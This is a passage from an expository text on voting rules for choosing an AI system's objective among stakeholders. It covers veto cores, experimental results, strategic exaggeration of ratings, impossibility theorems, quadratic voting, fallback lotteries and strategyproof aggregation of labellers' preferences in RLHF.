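Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's rule to ballots with a line. In their disapproval veto core (DVC), a group of s voters blocks candidate x if two conditions hold:

- **Agreement:** 1 − b < s/n, where b is the share of the list that every member of the group prefers to x.
- **Rejection:** no member of the group accepts x.

The quantity 1 − b is the share of the list, including x, that at least one member of the group likes no better than x. Each voter has equal veto power, and a group that wants to remove x needs enough to cover this whole share. Under the rejection condition, people who find every candidate acceptable block nothing, whereas Moulin's original rule could still remove their last choices.

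Dong and colleagues prove that a rule must block at least every candidate the DVC blocks if it identifies the group responsible for each exclusion, lets a perfectly united minority block its proportional share, and meets three consistency conditions.

### A case with ten voters

Suppose a panel of ten is choosing among five versions of the health assistant. A follows instructions without a limit, L, C and T have loose, medium and tight harm limits respectively, and B minimises harm. Each panel member considers a version unacceptable if they grade it below 0.5.

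| | A | L | C | T | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six supporters of A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each of four supporters of B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total rating | 6 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Number who accept it | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A has the highest total, and six of the ten panel members accept it, but the four supporters of B can block A under the DVC. They all prefer the other four objectives to A, so b is 0.8 and 1 − b is 0.2, which is less than their 0.4 share of the panel. None of them accepts A, so the rejection condition also holds.

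They can't block L, because blocking requires 1 − b to be below their share. They all prefer B, T and C to L, so 1 − b is 0.4, which equals their share. The six supporters of A block both T and B. L and C remain, and L has the higher total.

The minority's power depends on its members agreeing. If two of the four disliked L even more than A, the group would need enough power to remove both objectives before it could remove either one. It wouldn't have enough, so A would win.

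Which objectives a group can block also depends on the list, because near-copies change the shares. If someone added a near-copy of B, the four could block L as well. If someone added two near-copies of A, the four would have to block three of the seven objectives, or 43% of the list, to remove every version of A, so the version they disliked least would survive. Merging near-copies before the vote prevents both problems. Measuring shares by volume, as Alamdari and colleagues do, also prevents them for policies in a well-defined environment.

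### More weight for widely rejected candidates

The DVC protects minorities but doesn't require an objective to have much support. Suppose that in the original health assistant case, the 55 supporters of A reject B and the 45 supporters of B reject A. The DVC then removes A and B and leaves C, even if nobody accepts C.

The approval-weighted veto core (AWVC) fixes this by comparing the group with the number of people who accept the candidate, a, instead of with all the voters:

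1 − b < s/a

The rejection condition stays the same, and a candidate that nobody accepts fails automatically. If more than half of the voters reject x, then s is larger than a and those voters can block x, whatever else they think. Each surviving candidate is therefore acceptable to at least half the voters.

In the panel of ten, A and L each have six acceptances, so the four opponents have a weight of 4/6, or 0.67. Blocking L requires a weight of 0.4, so they can block it as well as A, which leaves only C.

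Dong and colleagues also considered doubling everyone's veto budget in the DVC. This guarantees majority acceptance too, but it gives small groups much more power. The table shows the share of the list that a united group can block even if everyone else accepts everything.

| Group's share of voters | DVC | AWVC | DVC with doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
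| 45% | 45% | 82% | 90% |

Under doubling, a newcomer who rejects a candidate can also, oddly, unblock it, because a larger electorate reduces the blocking group's share. Dong and colleagues found cases of this in 56 of 60 elections built from kidney-allocation data. It can't happen under the AWVC, because a newcomer who rejects the candidate leaves *a* unchanged.

### Removing candidates when a better one exists

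The disapproval Smith set is defined by comparing candidates in pairs. A voter supports x over y if they accept x but not y, or if they reject both and prefer x. Voters who accept both abstain. The set contains every candidate that can reach each of the others through a chain of pairwise wins or ties. If everyone accepts some candidate, the set contains only candidates that everyone accepts.

This can greatly reduce the total rating in a large group. Suppose 99 stakeholders rate X at 1 and one rates it just below the line, while all 100 accept Y but rate it at 0.5. The disapproval Smith set keeps only Y, whose total rating is 50, compared with at least 99 for X. The set also doesn't guarantee a veto to any group smaller than half of the stakeholders. Dong and colleagues suggest applying it to the survivors of the AWVC, which satisfies all three principles, but organisers who care about total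 ratings have reason to hesitate before adding it.

None of these rules uses the size of the ratings. The approval threshold uses only the line, and the two veto cores and the disapproval Smith set use the line and the order. The organisers therefore don't need a common scale at this stage, but the vetoes treat a rating just below the line the same as a rating of 0 if the order is the same.

### What happened on five datasets

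Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 1,048 elections:

- **CoVal:** 319 elections in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could flag answers as unacceptable.
- **Political:** nine elections from surveys in which people both accepted candidates and rated or ranked them.
- **Kidney:** 60 elections in which 301 people's stated priorities determined their ratings of 100 invented transplant recipients.
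- **Moral Machine:** 60 elections in which 137 countries acted as voters on 100 randomly generated driving policies.
- **Synthetic:** 600 elections with 50 simulated voters and five candidates.

Two of the rules use the size of the ratings. One accepts a candidate if its average rating is at least as high as the average of the voters' lines. The other picks the candidate with the smallest total shortfall, where a shortfall is how far a rating falls below that voter's line.

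The table counts elections in which a rule let through at least one candidate that violated a principle. In the first two columns of results, the number before the slash covers the 448 elections based on people's answers and the number after it covers the 600 synthetic ones. The last column covers the 235 elections with a candidate that everyone accepted.

| Rule | Fewer than half accept it | A minority could block it | Not everyone accepts it, though an alternative has everyone's acceptance |
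|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 / 0 | 87 / 115 | 210 |
| DVC | 181 / 347 | 0 / 0 | 214 |
| AWVC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 192 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 8 / 106 | 0 / 24 | 0 |
| AWVC, then Smith set | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Average rating above average line | 55 / 3 | 39 / 3 | 192 |
| Smallest shortfall | 9 / 95 | 0 / 18 | 0 |

The minority figures for the average-rating rule leave out the political elections, for which the paper gives no result.

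The zeros for the veto cores follow from the theorems, so the other rules' failure rates are more informative. A majority threshold let through a candidate that a minority was entitled to block in 50 of the 319 CoVal elections and 37 of the 60 kidney elections. The DVC instead let through candidates with little support. In a typical political election, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular candidate it kept.

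The AWVC avoided both problems, but unlike the DVC, it does not guarantee that at least one candidate remains. It was also more selective in further synthetic tests with 5 to 50 candidates, keeping about 27–30% of them, compared with 55–60% for the DVC. In 132 of 175 CoVal elections and all 60 Moral Machine elections, it kept candidates that some voters rejected even though every voter accepted another candidate.

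Only CoVal and the political surveys asked people what they found acceptable. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues derived the lines from people's estimated preferences, for example by counting every recipient with a positive score as acceptable. They also didn't measure how much the vetoes lowered the total rating, which is what organisers who use that total most need to know.

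### Removing objectives, then choosing by ratings

The organisers can combine the line with the total-rating rule in two steps:

1. Remove every objective that fails the chosen test of acceptability, and publish which group blocked it or how many people accepted it.
2. Add up the ratings of the remaining objectives and choose the highest total.

Stakeholders should keep the ratings on the scale they set before removing any objectives, because rescaling them when only two objectives remain would turn the second step into a majority vote.

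For the panel of ten, the test used in the first step decides the result.

| Test in the first step | What remains | Winner by total rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, L, C, T, B | A |
| At least half accept it | A, L, C | A |
| DVC | L, C | L |
| AWVC | C | C |

Moving from A to C lowers the total by only 0.2 and raises the lowest rating from 0 to 0.55, which is a good trade for anyone who thinks the line of acceptability matters. Like the welfare floors described earlier, the test restricts which objectives can be selected for their total rating, but here the stakeholders say for themselves what they can't accept.

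The second step could also use rankings. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) mentions two such rules, serial veto and simultaneous veto, which each pick one winner from Moulin's core. Organisers who already have ratings they trust have little reason to use them.

### When nothing survives

With the AWVC or a high threshold, every objective may fail. The organisers should decide before the vote what to do if that happens, because each fallback favours somebody.

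**Keeping the present system** is natural if "below the line" means "worse than what we have now". But the present system may be worse for some stakeholders than any objective on the list. Putting it on the ballot, as Mueller did with the status quo, at least shows how people rate it.

The organisers can **add candidates** and hold a second vote. They know which group blocked each objective, and so whose objections a new candidate has to meet. If B's supporters blocked L and A's supporters blocked T, a limit between the two is worth trying. Organisers who must decide on the ballots they already have can't use this option.

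They could **lower the threshold** by accepting 40% support instead of 50%, or switch from the AWVC to the DVC, which always leaves at least one objective. But in the original 55–45 case, the DVC leaves C even if everyone rates it at 0.01. The smallest-shortfall rule is better here if the ratings are on a common scale. Suppose all 100 stakeholders set the line for acceptability at 0.9. If everyone rates C at 0.8, C wins because its total shortfall is 10, against 40.5 for A. If everyone rates C at 0.3, its shortfall rises to 60 and A wins.

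### Do vetoes favour the status quo?

A veto can only remove objectives, so it helps people who prefer the present system. They can set the line very high and reject everything else. Nobody can check whether an objection is sincere, and under these rules people lose nothing by rejecting an objective.

The usual reply is that a group's blocking power is proportional to its size. Under the DVC, B's 45 supporters can remove one of the three original objectives but not two, however strongly they claim to object. If they reject both A and C, they remove only A.

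This reply is weaker for the AWVC. Suppose A's 55 supporters accept C but B's supporters pretend not to. B's supporters then have a weight of 45/55, or 0.82, and blocking C takes only 0.67, so they can block it. They can also block A, and A's supporters can block B. No option is left, so the present system stays. Organisers who expect this could use the DVC and separately require that at least half of the stakeholders accept the winner. C would then survive with 55 acceptances. Dong and colleagues didn't test this combination, and they assume throughout that voters are truthful.

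Proportional power can still greatly reduce the total rating. With five objectives, any group larger than 20% of stakeholders can block an objective that all its members reject and rank last. Suppose 79 of 100 stakeholders rate A at 1, X at 0.1 and everything else lower, while the other 21 rate X at 1 and A at 0. If each camp accepts only its favourite, the DVC leaves only X, and the total falls from 79 to 28.9. Kizilkaya and Kempe, in *k-Approval Veto* (2025), likewise conclude that the veto core's strong protection of minorities greatly reduces overall welfare, which they measure with the distance model described earlier. They propose a range of rules that protect minorities less but also reduce welfare less.

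A proportional veto is milder than requiring unanimity, since one dissenter among 100 can't block any option when the list is short. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Llorente-Saguer, Bouton and Malherbe, 2016) also argues against unanimity, but proposes majority rule with veto power instead.

Another way to discourage overstated objections is to give more influence to people who accept more of the objectives. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong do this for pass-fail ballots. Their best rule guarantees that at least one member of a group accepts the winner if every member accepts at least a share f of the objectives and the group makes up more than 1 − f of the voters. With five objectives, people who accept only one must make up more than 80% of the voters to get this guarantee, while people who accept four need only more than 20%. Rejecting everything except your favourite therefore weakens your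 guarantee. But the rule can also penalise people who honestly find most of the objectives intolerable, and it doesn't stop anyone from exaggerating their ratings in the second step.

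## Guarding against exaggerated ratings

Stakeholders can also misreport their ratings. In the health assistant's case, C wins with 80 against 55 for A when everyone is honest. If 32 of A's 55 supporters report 0 for C instead of 0.8, C falls to 54.4 and A wins. Those 32 people then get an objective they rate at 1 instead of one they rate at 0.8, while B's 45 supporters get one they rate at 0. If only 31 misreport, C still wins with 55.2.

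Exaggeration can also be much harder to spot. If all 55 of A's supporters rate C 0.34, A wins by 55 to 54.7, and no single ballot looks strange.

B's supporters can respond by reporting C at 1, because they would much rather have C than A. A's side then needs 43 people, instead of 32, to report C at 0. But if all 55 do so, C can't get more than 45, and A wins whatever B's supporters report.

### Why graded ballots turn into pass-fail ballots

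One ballot changes the result only when two objectives are almost tied. Suppose a stakeholder values A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0. Let p be the chance of a near-tie between A and C, and q the chance of a near-tie between B and C. Raising C's rating slightly helps this stakeholder in proportion to 0.8q, because C might then beat B, and hurts them in proportion to 0.2p, because C might then beat A.

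In a large electorate, neither amount depends on the rating they have already given C. If a small increase helps, a bigger one helps more, so they should report 1, and if it hurts, they should report 0. Here, that means reporting 1 when q is more than a quarter of p and 0 when it is less. Because B is well behind, a near-tie is much more likely to be between A and C, so 0 is the better report.

Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier proved in 2014 that rating scales and pass-fail ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections. If everyone votes this way in the health assistant's case, A gets 55 and B and C get 45 each, so A wins, as it would in a vote for favourites. Organisers who expect this could use a pass-fail ballot from the start. Prasad recommends this kind of ballot, partly because he expects it to be harder to manipulate.

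However, C leads by 25 points when everyone rates honestly, and one false 0 reduces that lead by only 0.8. Exaggerating is pointless unless a stakeholder expects a close result or knows that many others will exaggerate too. Stakeholders can learn this from a published poll or an organised campaign.

It is hard to say how many people would exaggerate. Antoinette Baujard and colleagues invited French voters to try rating ballots with several scales, including one from 0 to 20, alongside the 2012 presidential election. Participants used the scales differently, and grades on one didn't simply translate into grades on another. But these ballots couldn't affect the election, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The organisers of a binding vote would do better to work out how many exaggerators it would take to change the result, which in this example is 58% of A's supporters.

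### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can ever gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the theorem shows that every strategyproof rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their way.

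Using ratings doesn't eliminate strategic voting. Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which Vlek states in *Allan Gibbard* for any kind of ballot, shows that if at least three outcomes are possible and every voter always has a ballot that is best whatever the others do, then one voter is a dictator. The total-rating rule is not a dictatorship, so it must sometimes reward strategic voting. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does.

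Slightly more rules qualify if the outcome can be chosen by lottery. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, proved that any rule giving every voter a best ballot in this sense must be a random mixture of unilateral rules, in which only one person can influence the outcome, and duple rules, in which the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options.

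One such mixture draws two objectives at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the health assistant, A beats both B and C, and C beats B, so the rule picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. The expected total is 63.3, higher than A's 55. But the rule gives C the same chance even when everyone rates it at 0.3. And if all 100 people wanted B, the rule would still pick another objective a third of the time, because a third of the draws leave B out.

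If the organisers require that an objective everyone likes best must win, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which draw one stakeholder with fixed probabilities and choose that person's favourite. Aanund Hylland proved this in 1980, and it holds even when the rule can use ratings. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof and an example of the drawback, in which a thousand people each have a different favourite but the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, however much they like it.

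Dutta and colleagues also found that strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship become possible if people can't perceive very small differences in value, so that any two options they rate differently are at least some fixed distance apart. As that distance shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. A coarse rating scale therefore allows some other strategyproof rules, but it doesn't make the total-rating rule strategyproof.

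### How much a truthful rule has to give up

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, relax strategyproofness by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average when the others are honest too. In their model, two people choose among three options, and each knows that the other ranks them in the opposite order. Each rates their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, but only they know their own value for the middle option, t₁ for the first person and t₂ for the second.

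With equal weights, the middle option gives the highest total whenever t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. Börgers and Postl prove that no truthful rule chooses it in exactly those cases. People would overstate how much they like the middle option unless a higher chance of getting it came with a lower chance of getting their favourite.

The proof shows how large these chances must be. When t₁ + t₂ is below 1, one way to make honest rating each person's best choice is to give the first person's favourite a probability of 1 − t₂ and the second person's a probability of 1 − t₁. If t₁ is 0.3 and t₂ is 0.4, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3, more than the maximum of 1. Any other truthful rule that always chose efficiently would need the same probabilities on average, so no such rule can exist.

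But the best truthful rule comes very close to the ideal. Börgers and Postl calculated this rule numerically for private values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule differs from the ideal mainly by rejecting the compromise when one person values it at less than about 0.08, even if the other values it highly. The loss is about 0.015% of total value. Across 100 different distributions of private values, the loss stayed below 0.025%.

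Getting honest ratings lowers the total more when the weights are unequal. Suppose the two people stand for the health assistant's camps, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. An efficient rule would never pick B, so B's supporters would have nothing to lose by claiming that C is worth 1. A rule that keeps ratings honest therefore has to pick B sometimes, even though A would give a higher total. The largest loss Börgers and Postl found at any weighting was about 5%.

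These results suggest that private information about a compromise need not make the outcome much worse. The results are harder to apply to 100 stakeholders. The best rule requires knowing how likely each private value is, and it assumes that the two people's values are independent. It also chooses between the two favourites with probabilities that follow no obvious pattern, which would be hard to explain to people who lost.

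### Medians and random ballots

Using medians limits how much one person can gain by exaggerating. A supporter of A who rates C at 0.1 is already below C's median of 0.8, so lowering that rating to 0 doesn't change the median. Someone above the median can lower it by dropping their rating below it, but only as far as the next grade down. In this case, though, A wins by median even when nobody exaggerates, so the organisers would lose the compromise they wanted to protect.

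Medians work better when people are choosing one number, such as the harm limit in C, and each person likes a number less the further it is from their ideal. Nobody can then move the median towards their own ideal by exaggerating. The organisers could use the median to set the limit before the main vote. But if 55 people want no limit and 45 want the strictest one, the median is no limit.

Drawing one stakeholder's ballot at random and using their favourite removes every reason to lie, but it can never pick C, so the expected total is 50.5 instead of 80.

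### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and v votes for one option cost v² credits:

v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ² ≤ budget

The first vote for an option takes 1 credit, the second 3 more, the third 5 more, and so on. If every vote took 1 credit, people would put all their credits into the option they cared about most. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, they do best to spread their votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about each option, as long as one extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome for each.

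Suppose everyone has 100 credits. A supporter of A who values A at 1 and C at 0.8 could buy 8 votes for A and 6 for C, which cost 64 and 36 credits. If B's supporters do the same with B and C, the totals are 600 for C, 440 for A and 360 for B, so C wins.

But a supporter of A could spend all 100 credits on 10 votes for A. That adds only 2 votes to A but takes 6 from C. If 21 people do this, A wins by 482 to 474. If the ballot also allows votes against an option, 7 votes for A and 7 against C use 98 credits, and 14 people are enough for A to win, compared with 32 under the total-rating rule.

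Quadratic voting therefore protects a compromise poorly when there is only one choice to make. It was designed for separate decisions, where spending more on one leaves less for the others. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl's main argument for it also concerns a yes-or-no vote in which people pay with money. Quadratic voting would suit the organisers better if stakeholders were also voting on, say, the assistant's privacy rules and which languages it should speak.

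Surveys provide some evidence that quadratic voting measures strength of preference well. In 2017, David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to a quadratic survey or an ordinary agree–disagree scale, and concluded that the quadratic version gave a clearer picture of the people who cared most. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues reported in 2021 that, with a large enough budget, quadratic answers were closer than ordinary ratings to what people did when something was at stake. Neither result shows that people would answer honestly if their answers chose an objective for everyone.

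### A fallback lottery

Heitzig and Simmons propose making people risk a worse outcome if they refuse a consensus. In their basic method, each person submits a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the organisers draw one fallback ballot at random and choose the option it names.

If everyone names C, each stakeholder gets 0.8. If anyone refuses, the lottery is used instead, which is worth only 0.55 to a supporter of A and 0.45 to a supporter of B. Agreeing is therefore better even for someone who cares only about their own result, and a majority can't outvote the compromise.

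In Börgers and Postl's setting, a similar rule would choose the compromise if both people preferred it to a coin toss between their favourites. With equal weights and evenly spread private values, this rule would lose about 3.6% of total value, much more than the best truthful rule loses, but the organisers could explain the rule in a sentence.

The main weakness is that one holdout can block C. The holdout may honestly hate C, want to disrupt the vote or have made a mistake on the form, and in each case the expected total falls from 80 to 50.5. The organisers could require only 90 matching ballots, but then up to ten people might get an objective they rate at 0, with no share in the lottery.

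People can also use the fallback ballot as a threat. Suppose B's supporters rate C at 0.5 and A at 0.1. The lottery is worth 0.505 to them, so they would refuse C. If A's supporters instead name on their fallback ballots an extreme objective that B's supporters rate at 0, the lottery is worth only 0.45 to B's supporters, so they prefer C. The threat is risky for A's supporters because they may end up with the extreme objective.

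#### Conditional approval

A later method, MaxParC, avoids giving one person a veto. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes how stakeholders using it can commit conditionally to approving a compromise. For example, a stakeholder can promise to approve C if at least 90% of people do. Once the organisers know whose conditions hold, they draw one person's ballot at random and choose whichever of that person's approved options has the most approvals overall.

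Suppose all 100 stakeholders would approve C on that condition, but ten supporters of A then refuse. The other 90 still approve it, so C gets a 90% chance and A gets 10%. The average falls to 0.72 for B's supporters and rises to 0.82 for A's, so A's supporters gain slightly from the refusal. If an eleventh person refuses, everyone's condition fails, and the result is the lottery between A and B. The threshold therefore allows a few holdouts while discouraging a large group from joining them.

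Heitzig and colleagues also study automatic bargaining over lotteries, which uses the Nash product described earlier. If the same 32 supporters of A report 0 for C, this method picks A with about 43% probability and C with 57%. A's supporters then get 0.89 on average instead of 0.8, while B's supporters get 0.45, compared with 0 under the total-rating rule. If 42 or more of A's supporters exaggerate, C drops out and A's supporters get only 0.55.

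Some people will object to leaving the decision to chance. In an experiment with real money, a sizeable share of participants preferred a method like this to voting for favourites, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. The organisers may therefore need to get agreement on the method before anyone knows which group is larger.

If stakeholders can negotiate, they may not need a lottery. In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) describe a procedure in which two parties take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. They prove that the procedure leads to an efficient compromise based on a common scale if both parties think ahead. The procedure doesn't help organisers who have only one round of ballots.

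### Strategic reporting in AI training

Developers who average people's preferences face the same problem. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study the method described earlier of averaging feature weights, as proposed for self-driving cars. They assume that the members of each group, a majority and a minority, have identical preferences, and they represent each group's weights as a vector.

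The minority gets less than its share even when everyone is honest. If it makes up 25% of the population and the two arrows are at right angles, it gets its way in about 20% of the cases where the groups disagree. When the arrows are 150° apart, this falls to about 9%.

Strategic reporting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt the arrow representing its reported preferences the other way, so that the average matches its true preferences. If a 25% minority pulls the average as far as it can, a tilt of about 19.5° is enough to offset it. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle on fixed reports, the majority wins every disputed case. They also argue informally that people can reach this result without colluding if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

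With a 55–45 split, if the two groups' arrows are more than about 125° apart, at least one group can always do better by changing its report, so no pair of fixed reports is stable. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the reason to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

#### One dishonest labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single labeller can do serious damage when training adds up estimates of each person's reward function. In the paper's example, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Action *a* has 0.5 of each feature, and action *b* has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers report honestly, the system chooses *a*, which is worth 0.5 to each of them.

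If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second likes it, the two weights cancel. The system then chooses *b*, which is worth 0.75 to the first labeller and nothing to the second. In the worst case, one labeller can destroy almost all of the available value by exaggerating their preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Making the method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce the total value it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total value, or 1% for 100 labellers. This worst-case limit follows from the same theorem that forces a choice between dictators and fixed pairs.

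Their alternative is approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median of each weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons would halve this maximum gain. The proof assumes that policies can adjust every feature independently and that the comparisons cover the range of policies a dishonest labeller might bring about.

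The guarantee of high total value also relies on the median approaching the average as more labellers join. This wouldn't happen if the labellers were split into two opposed camps. If 55 people give safety a weight of 0 and 45 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.45 but the median is 0. The method might resist exaggeration very well and still give no weight to the views of the 45 people who value safety.

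#### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof rules as exactly those that give each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on what the others reported. The total-rating rule fails this test because, in a close vote, a supporter of A might get C with an honest ballot when a different ballot would have given them A.

Voting by issues is provably strategyproof within the impact-space framework. Each person reports only which option they prefer on each question, not how strongly, so they have no way to exaggerate. Extra support for an option also never makes it less likely to win. Random dictatorship belongs to the same family, as does RLHF on pooled comparisons when it matches a randomly drawn labeller.

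In the earlier example with fasting plans and blood tests, a majority vote on each question makes the assistant answer both, for a total of 2.75, while answering only about blood tests would give 20.25. B's supporters care ten times as much about the fasting question as about the blood test, but they can't express that in a majority vote.

### Signs of exaggeration in the data

An honest stakeholder who hates C will report 0, just like a dishonest one who likes it. The organisers therefore shouldn't throw out a ballot because it looks strategic. But patterns across many ballots can show whether exaggeration might have decided the result:

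- Ratings of C split into two groups within one camp, such as 32 zeros and 23 ratings near 0.8, with few in between. Honest disagreement can also look like this, so the organisers should check whether the two groups gave different reasons.
- Many people rate C at 0 but mark it as acceptable, or put it clearly above B in a separate ranking.
- A camp rates C much lower in the binding vote than it did in a pilot that couldn't affect the outcome, while its ratings of objectives with no chance of winning stay the same.
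- Ratings of the two front-runners move towards 0 and 1 after someone publishes a poll.
- In training data, a few labellers give very large weights to a feature that hardly affects anyone else's choices.

The organisers can also recount the ballots with some of the suspicious ratings replaced by the pilot average for that camp. If A beat C by 55 to 54.4 and the pilot average was 0.8, correcting a single false 0 would raise C to 55.2 and reverse the result. If C beat A by 80 to 55 and B's supporters had all inflated their ratings of C from 0.6 to 0.8, correcting them would lower C to 71, and C would still win.
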